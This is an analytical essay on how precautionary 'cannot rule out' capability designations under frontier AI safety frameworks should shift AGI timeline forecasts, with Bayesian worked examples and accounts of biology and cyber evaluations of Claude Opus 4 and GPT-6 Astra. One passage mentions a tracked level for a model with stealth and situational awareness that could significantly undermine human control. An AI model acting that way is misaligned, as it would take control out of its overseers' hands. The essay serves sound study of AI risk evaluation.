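# How much a "cannot rule out" safety designation should change an AGI timeline forecast

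## What a "cannot rule out" designation says, and what a timeline forecast predicts

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that sort those models into risk tiers. Each tier has a capability threshold, which is a written description of what a model must be able to do to belong there, such as help a person with little training make a biological weapon. The company commits to safeguards for models in each tier, and its public decision to place a model in a tier is a designation. A designation is confirmed when the company has concluded that the model crossed the threshold. If the company has not reached that conclusion but acts because it could not show that the model lacks the capability, the designation is precautionary, and the company usually says that it "cannot rule out" a crossing.

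Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Researchers, professional forecasters and survey panels estimate when it will arrive and revise their estimates as evidence comes in. A precautionary designation looks like such evidence, because a company with privileged access to a new model has announced that the model may have alarming capabilities. How much the designation should change a forecast depends on exactly what the company has claimed and which event the forecast predicts.

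### The three tier systems

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025 defines the levels as sets of safeguards, with ASL-2 as the baseline. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Two capability thresholds trigger ASL-3 safeguards. A model crosses CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It crosses AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-4 requires only the security half of ASL-3, plus a written case that Anthropic has the risks of misaligned goals under control.

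Anthropic's staff fully test a model when it is "notably more capable" than the last one they fully tested. They send a report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and those two decide whether to clear the model. If they cannot, Anthropic applies the ASL-3 safeguards and runs further tests to check that ASL-4 is unnecessary. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "ASL" only for safeguards already in place for existing models. The company's periodic Risk Reports discuss whether it has crossed a threshold.

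OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way a model can reach Critical is by finding and building working "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects under the oversight of a board committee. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models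 also need them during development. If a model is Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still uses this framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research together with misalignment. The company runs "early warning evaluations" before the first outside release of a new frontier model. If the model has reached a critical level, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release, with the help of a safety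 case, a structured argument that the safeguards suffice. It leaves that judgment to "the appropriate governance function" and does not name its members. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), calls the governance section thin and notes how much the framework relies on internal judgment. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks.

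### Crossed, may have crossed, has not crossed, not assessed

Press accounts of these decisions can easily confuse four different statements about a model: that it has crossed the threshold, that it may have, that it has not, and that nobody assessed it.

OpenAI made the strongest of these statements in September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) shifted the meaning slightly by referring to a "critical" cybersecurity *risk*. OpenAI's finding concerned *capability*, meaning what the model can do with the right tools and access, whereas risk also depends on the safeguards and on who gets to use the model. Capability is the relevant measure for a question about the pace of AI progress.

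Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic took a similar position on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3 but applied it anyway.

A non-activation is an assessment that leaves a model below the higher tier. It can be made confidently or with reservations. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". One assessment can also be both a designation and a non-activation. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity, which was a designation at that level and a non-activation at the next level up.

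A model may lack a designation because its developer never assessed it against a threshold, which is easy to mistake for a decision that the designation was unnecessary. Anthropic's 2025 policy required no further testing of a model unless it was "notably more capable", defined as a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. Anthropic also had no formal threshold for cyberattack in 2025, only a commitment to keep investigating, so the lack of a cyber designation for a Claude model that year is almost no evidence of how well the model could hack.

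### Why "may have" can be enough

Anthropic's 2025 policy placed the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Staff had to make the "required showing" that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques for improving finished models. They had to map the likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to get dangerous results from a version without safety training, using the resources of a realistic attacker, and forecast how scores might rise before the next round of tests. If the showing failed, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

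A model can fail that test without having crossed the threshold. It may be below the threshold but too close to it, because Anthropic left headroom for improvements in the months after testing. Or the tests may be too weak to support a conclusion. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote, describing a possibly substantial period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. An actual crossing, a near miss and an inconclusive test can all lead to the same public announcement, so a forecaster who reads it as "the model has crossed" ignores the last two possibilities.

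OpenAI's rules also allow it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold without definitive evidence, but do not require it to. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model crossed, find that it did not, or request deeper research. "Cannot rule out" is not a listed outcome. But OpenAI allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) placed the product at High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition.

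Google DeepMind handles uncertainty with separate "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, which usually centres on safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may just move the alert threshold. One of the new tracked levels, on stealth and situational awareness, includes uncertainty in its definition. A model reaches this level if its abilities are such that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Even a firm finding that a model had reached this level would be a finding about what the company could not rule out.

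A precautionary designation is also provisional. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 if later testing showed the model had not crossed the threshold.

### The main designations since May 2025

The table includes three non-activations for comparison. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set off the cyber alert without reaching the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* entry in ConductAtlas' archive of company documents.

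| Date | Company | Model | Domain | Tier in question | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | ASL-3 | Precautionary |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | AI R&D-4 | Non-activation |
| February 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | Critical Capability Level | Non-activation |
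| By August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | Critical (placed at High) | Non-activation |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra, before release | Cybersecurity | Critical | Precautionary |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Confirmed |

The list is selective and has no entries for models released between the launch of GPT-6 Astra and December 2026. A model's absence does not mean that its developer cleared it. Astra appears twice because OpenAI first announced its doubt and then its conclusion, so a forecaster should not count the two rows as independent evidence about two models.

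### What a timeline forecast predicts

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date of a precisely worded AGI milestone. For each year, it gives the probability that the milestone will have happened by then. The probability need not reach 100%, because the milestone may never happen. The median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), for example, reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The milestone is a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent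 human labour.

The Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of its own panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among experts and about the same among superforecasters. The Institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

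Those dates are conditional, which headlines usually omit. Using the experts' medians, the probability of the milestone is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. A straight line between the two points puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each expert's own product, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel said. The panel also estimated when a majority would agree that the milestone had been reached, which could be some time after the system exists.

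*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a different event, the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its dates can't be compared directly with the panel's, but the direction of revision can still be informative. The project's forecasts had moved slightly earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) found that every forecaster it tracked who revised a timeline between January and April 2026 also moved it earlier.

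The Institute's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so its panelists could already take the 2025 designations into account but could not have known about OpenAI's August announcement about Astra. Its forecast is therefore a reasonable baseline for judging the effect of Astra's designation, but a poor one for Claude Opus 4's.

### A risk threshold beside the milestone

A model can cross Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold while falling far short of the AGI milestone. It crosses the threshold by giving people with basic technical training significant help in one dangerous field. The human still does much of the work, and the model need not match a top professional at anything else. The AGI milestone requires the system itself to outperform strong professionals in law, accounting, engineering and every other mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited price. A system that could do all that would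 very probably cross CBRN-3 if someone removed its safeguards, but a model that crosses CBRN-3 could still be mediocre at law.

The milestone also requires a product on the market, while capability thresholds are about what a model can do before safeguards restrict it. A designation can also delay a product. For example, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

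Some thresholds are much closer to the milestone. Models can cross the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy by becoming able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That cost limit is nearly the same as the Institute's, and the work is demanding and professional, though it covers two occupations at one company. A designation based on this ability would bear on an AGI forecast far more directly than the designations in the table, which all concern weapons or hacking.

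## How a designation changes a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives the AGI milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. A developer then announces it cannot rule out that its new model has crossed a capability threshold. How much the forecaster should change the 30% depends on how much more likely that announcement was if AGI is coming by the end of 2032 than if it is not.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

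The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Statisticians often call it a Bayes factor. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) traces that name to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant, reports that Turing spoke of the "factor in favour of a hypothesis".

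Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a die that may be loaded to land on six a third of the time. A fair die does so a sixth of the time, so a six has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other number has a ratio of 4/5 and lowers those odds slightly. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however dramatic it is. If developers made "cannot rule out" announcements just as often when AGI was decades away as when it was close, a forecaster should ignore them.

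### From an announcement to a date

A designation is evidence that a model crossed a threshold, which is in turn evidence that AI is advancing fast enough for AGI to come early.

A jury faces the same problem when a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. It has to judge whether the witness is right, and then how strongly being at the scene points to guilt. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, worked out likelihood ratios for such chains of inference and warned against confusing testimony about an event with the event itself. Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2024), in *A probabilistic graphical model for assessing equivocal evidence*, apply the same reasoning to forensic laboratories, which can report a DNA match that does not exist.

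For designations, let S be the milestone arriving by the end of 2032, C the model having crossed the threshold, and D the developer's designation of the model. The vertical bar means "given". Then:

P(D|S) = P(D|C) × P(C|S) + P(D|not C) × P(not C|S)

A developer can designate a model that crossed the threshold or one that did not, and the formula adds the probabilities of these two cases. Replacing S with "not S" throughout gives P(D|not S), and dividing P(D|S) by P(D|not S) gives the likelihood ratio.

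### The baseline example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative assumptions. The 30% prior is higher than the estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median answers imply about 20% by 2039.

P(D|C), the chance that the developer designates a model that has crossed, is 0.95. It is high because a developer that must designate any model it cannot show to be safe, as Anthropic's policy required, will designate nearly every model that has crossed. It will also designate many that have not, so the false-alarm rate, P(D|not C), is 0.40. A false alarm can occur even when the developer follows its policy exactly. The rate would be much lower for a confirmed designation.

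The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.50 if AGI is coming by 2032, written P(C|S), and 0.35 if it is not, written P(C|not S).

Some gap between those two numbers is reasonable, because AI models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies use scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent.

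The gap should not be very wide, though. A model's release date explains about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor, so a crossing partly shows that the model is new, which the forecaster already knew. When Zhu removed the effect of dates, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. A model that scores high for its release date on one test therefore still tends to do so on others, but less reliably. Models also specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one capability number predicts scores well, but cites an analysis in which Claude models were often strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and professional tasks, so applying the result to a model's ability to help with biological weapons is a further extrapolation.

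With these inputs:

P(D|S) = 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.675

P(D|not S) = 0.95 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.5925

likelihood ratio = 0.675 / 0.5925 ≈ 1.14

The odds rise from 0.429 to 0.488, and the forecast from 30% to about 32.8%.

The same calculation in whole numbers may be easier to follow. Imagine 20,000 possible futures that match what the forecaster knew before the announcement.

| | Model crossed | Crossed and designated | Model did not cross | Did not cross but designated | All designated |
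|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone by end of 2032 (6,000 futures) | 3,000 | 2,850 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 4,050 |
| No milestone by then (14,000 futures) | 4,900 | 4,655 | 9,100 | 3,640 | 8,295 |

The developer designates the model in 12,345 of the futures, and the milestone arrives by 2032 in 4,050 of those, or 32.8%.

The announcement raises the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 39.5% to 60.8%. The AGI forecast changes much less, partly because the model also crosses the threshold in many futures without early AGI, and partly because the forecaster had already given a designation a 62% chance.

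Turing measured evidence in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which one deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. I. J. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. The baseline designation provides a little over half a deciban of evidence. A forecaster who reacts strongly to the announcement is probably overreacting, or reacting to something else in it.

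### Why no report can beat certainty

If the developer had proved that the model crossed the threshold, the false-alarm rate would no longer matter. The likelihood ratio would be P(C|S) / P(C|not S) = 0.50 / 0.35, or 1.43, and the forecast would rise to 38.0%. If the forecaster instead knew that the model had not crossed the threshold, the forecast would fall to 24.8%.

Any report about the crossing leaves the forecaster somewhere between those two states. If q is the probability of a crossing after the report, then:

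new forecast = q × 38.0% + (1 − q) × 24.8%

Taroni and colleagues use this weighted average for evidence that is itself uncertain, and credit it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When q is 60.8%, the average is again 32.8%. Because q cannot exceed 100%, the forecast cannot exceed 38.0%, no matter what the developer reports or how many outside experts agree with it.

*Screening off generalized* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2021) gives a formula for how much a report raises a forecast, as a share of the largest possible rise. The baseline designation raises the probability of a crossing from 39.5% to 60.8%, which is 35% of the way to certainty. The forecast therefore moves 35% of the way from 30% to 38.0%, its value if a crossing were certain, and ends at about 32.8%. Perfect tests would add only about five more percentage points.

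A second limit is that the likelihood ratio can never exceed P(D|C) / P(D|not C), which is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, in the baseline. If the false-alarm rate, P(D|not C), were 0.80, this limit would fall to about 1.2, and a designation would be weak evidence even if crossing the threshold were nearly the same thing as reaching AGI. Schum and Martin make the general point that a chain cannot be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is.

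They also found that testimony is weaker evidence when the event it reports is rare. Suppose P(C|S) is 0.10 and P(C|not S) is 0.07. Their ratio is still 1.43, so knowing for certain that the threshold was crossed would move the forecast as much as before. But the likelihood ratio of the designation drops to 1.04 and the forecast reaches only 30.8%, because about five in six designations would now be false alarms. A "cannot rule out" announcement about a threshold that few models could have crossed may therefore deserve less weight than its subject suggests.

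The weighted average also shows why it would be useful for developers to publish their own probability of a crossing. "Cannot rule out" could mean 60% or 20%. If a forecaster fully trusted a developer who said 20%, the forecast would fall to 27.4%, because the forecaster's initial probability of a crossing was about twice as high. The developer might still be right to apply stronger safeguards at 20%.

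### When a designation reveals more than a crossing

The calculation assumes that the designation depends on S only through C, so once the forecaster knows whether the model crossed, learning that AGI will arrive by 2032 should not change the probability that the developer designated the model. Philosophers say that the crossing then "screens off" the designation from the milestone. Atkinson and Peijnenburg trace the term to Hans Reichenbach and show that evidence passing along such a chain generally loses strength. Without screening off, the designation can carry information about the milestone beyond whether the model crossed, and the ceiling may not hold.

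Leakage can happen because developers know things about their future models that outsiders do not. Anthropic started putting ASL-3 in place after Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need it, "in anticipation of near future model releases". In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company expected upcoming models to reach its High level. A developer that sees rapid progress in its unreleased models may be quicker to designate the current one, and the same progress may mean AGI is near.

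The forecast could exceed the ceiling if the false-alarm rate depends on whether AGI is coming by 2032. In an extreme case, with the other inputs unchanged, that rate is 0.90 if AGI is coming by then and 0.30 if it is not. The likelihood ratio becomes 1.75 and the forecast rises to 42.9%, which is more than proof of the crossing alone would justify. Schum and Martin describe the same effect in court, where a witness's behavior can be evidence in addition to the event the witness reports.

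Near misses are another, probably more common, source of leakage. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example from Queen Victoria's family. Her son Leopold had haemophilia, his daughter Alice carried the gene, and Alice's son Rupert had the disease. Rupert's chance of haemophilia is one half if we know only that Alice was a carrier, but slightly higher if we know only that Leopold had haemophilia, because Alice might have had the disease herself and would then have been certain to pass it to a son. The "not a carrier" group includes both healthy women and women with haemophilia.

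"Not crossed" also covers both models just below the threshold and models far below it. Suppose a developer designates 80% of the near misses but only 20% of the models far below. Suppose also that near misses make up half of the uncrossed models if AGI is coming by 2032, and a third if it is not. The false-alarm rate is then 0.50 if AGI is coming by 2032 and 0.40 if it is not, and the forecast rises to 34.4% instead of 32.8%.

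Leakage could also reduce the update, for example if a close race to AGI made companies reluctant to designate their models. Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that the evidence still shifts the probability in the expected direction as long as the leaks do not, on balance, shift it the other way.

A forecaster should also check whether the information a designation reveals is new. Anyone who had already revised a forecast after OpenAI's June 2025 statement should not have counted the same expectation again when the designation arrived in July. Participants in Schum and Martin's experiments tended to make this mistake with repeated testimony when they judged a body of evidence as a whole, but not when they assessed its parts one at a time.

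### Invented numbers

Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of "cannot rule out" designations, and nobody can rerun history to see how often models cross thresholds in futures without AGI. The inputs to the ratio are therefore judgements, so a value of 1.14 looks more precise than it is.

*The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (Meester, 2019) raises this objection to an analysis of a Dutch homicide case. The analyst had estimated that a bundle of evidence was five times as likely if the suspect was guilty. "Why 5? Why not 25?" Meester asks. Dutch courts had dismissed every full-case calculation he mentions, and one court complained that numbers create "an impression of objectivity". *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) criticises experts who present their own likelihood ratio as the weight others should give the evidence.

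These are good reasons not to copy the figure of 1.14 into a forecast, but weaker reasons to avoid the calculation, because any revision implies a likelihood ratio, even an unwritten one. Going from 30% to 50% implies a ratio of 2.33. With a false-alarm rate of 0.40 and no leakage, that makes sense only if the model had less than a 5% chance of crossing if AGI was not coming by 2032, and the developer designates more than 93% of the models that do cross. Few people who make such a jump would defend so low a chance of crossing when the threshold concerns help with biological weapons. Meester, too, uses Bayesian reasoning in his casework, mainly to check the logic, and adds numbers only where they have a sound basis.

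One way to handle doubtful inputs is to calculate the result under the least favourable choice of them. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) does this for process tracing, a method of testing explanations of individual cases. In one example, the standard Bayes factor is 20.67 and the worst case is 2.73. When the researcher gives a single memo ten times as much weight, these figures rise to 2,337 and 143.3. Reporting the results with and without the extra weight shows how much they depend on that decision.

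A forecaster can cap the effect of a designation by calculating the largest ratio they could defend. Suppose the forecaster accepts only two claims: that the model had at least a 35% chance of crossing even if AGI is not coming by 2032, and that the developer designates at least 40% of models that have not crossed. The ratio is then largest if early AGI guarantees a crossing and the developer designates every model that has crossed. Without leakage, this largest ratio is 1 / (0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65), or 1.64, which raises the forecast to 41.3%.

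Determining the direction of the update does not require exact numbers. The forecast probability should rise if developers are more likely to designate a model that has crossed the threshold than one that has not, if a crossing is more likely when AGI is near, and if leakage does not cancel the effect.

The update has no corresponding minimum size. If the developer designates models that haven't crossed the threshold almost as often as models that have, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the designation is almost worthless as evidence about AGI.

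## Why hard evaluations produce "cannot rule out"

The false-alarm rate depends first on how well a developer's tests distinguish models that have crossed a threshold from those that have not. The first precautionary designations, in 2025, concerned biological weapons, a field where the tests do this poorly.

### Why absence is hard to show

One convincing demonstration can show that a model has a capability, but to show that a model lacks it, testers must argue that no realistic attacker could elicit it with any prompts, tools or number of attempts. In biology, testers can't even settle the question by demonstration, because nobody will ask a novice to build a weapon as an experiment.

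Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test has a higher bar, and a model that clears it has probably crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and usually need human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A high score on a rule-out test only removes a reason for confidence that the model is below the threshold, so a developer can lose the ability to rule out a danger long before it has good evidence that the danger exists.

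The tests also use substitutes for the real task, such as written plans or questions about failed experiments. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the practices of eight AI companies. About 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic grading. Ho and Berg considered low benchmark scores reassuring but high scores "highly ambiguous", because answering questions leaves out so much of the practical work.

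Scores also depend on how hard testers work to get a model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. On one set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. On a virology task, Anthropic tested versions without safety training so that refusals would not lower the scores, but the finished models did better.

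Contamination can inflate scores. Models could solve some of Anthropic's computational biology tasks by finding the answers in published papers or remembering them from training, without doing the reasoning that Anthropic wanted to measure. Testers therefore have to allow for scores that understate or overstate a model's ability.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

The test closest to a real attack was a planning trial. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calls the ratio of a model group's score to the internet group's "uplift", and reported 1.70× for Sonnet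 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Every participant's plan still had critical failures.

Anthropic had published its thresholds three months earlier, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had exceeded it.

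That was a reasonable interpretation of such a small trial. Anthropic reported a spread of ±13 percentage points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift is 1.8× to 3.6×, which extends well below and well above the threshold. If they are standard errors, the interval is even wider.

Grading added more uncertainty. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric. That difference is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8× bar. Ho and Berg also noticed that, because the internet group scored 25%, reaching the upper bar of 5× would require a score of 125%. If scores are capped at 100%, no model could have reached that bar by this measure.

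The other main tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Bar | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 1.53× | 2.53× |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Lower than Opus 4 | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | Lower than Opus 4 | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the bar | Slightly higher |
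| Weapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 18 | 17 |
| Laboratory skills | Human level on all four parts | Lower than Opus 4 on three parts | Human level on three parts |

Opus 4's best result from five attempts at the first virology task cleared a rule-in bar. On the knowledge questions, it scored far below the bar and slightly behind Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The image questions could not help distinguish the two models because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days probing the new models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

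Anthropic concluded from this evidence that Opus 4 was well below ASL-4 and that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, but it did not determine whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It said it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution because the model clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on important tests. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

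Anthropic also says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to protect its next, most advanced model more strongly even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary, because it wanted to prepare early and practise. If Anthropic would have applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 almost regardless of the test results, the announcement itself had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A forecaster could still learn something from the scores in the system card. The tests did affect some decisions, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

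### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

A large laboratory trial came closest to testing how much Opus 4 could help a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, including Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus.

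Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

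This is evidence against a very large effect on ordinary novices, so a forecaster should lower the probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it does not rule out a crossing. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users did no better at growing cells, so a more skilled or determined group might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. By the time they published it, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

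Most human studies are much smaller. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 10 participants without a science background for written tasks and 47 with a science background for coding tasks. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, warns in its *Review of the CB risk determination* for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic's human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts.

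In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic's Risk Report from that month says only that the company was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic had not repeated the planning trial for Opus 4.6, so it listed Opus 4's result instead.

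In September 2026, according to WDBO, Anthropic said that Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a *sophisticated* user with dangerous biological research. This doesn't settle whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, which is about helping people with basic training. Anthropic did not reach a conclusion either way in any of these documents.

### How OpenAI set the bars for GPT-6 Astra

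OpenAI had the same difficulty in September 2026 with a much stronger model, Astra. It "precautionarily treated" Astra as High in biology and chemistry, separately from its confirmed finding in cybersecurity (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a preset "indicative threshold". For three, it took the threshold from the 80th percentile of a group of experts. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used the experts' most common answers.

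| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, but one pass depended on OpenAI counting refusals as correct answers. Astra declined many of the tacit-knowledge questions, and OpenAI counted them this way to get a cautious upper estimate. OpenAI also thinks the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra has one pass and one fail. The pass is on the same virology questions that Anthropic considered saturated in May 2025, when it used the experts' average of 22.1% as its bar. OpenAI's bar of 31% comes from the same 36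 experts. OpenAI says laboratory studies may yet change its conclusion.

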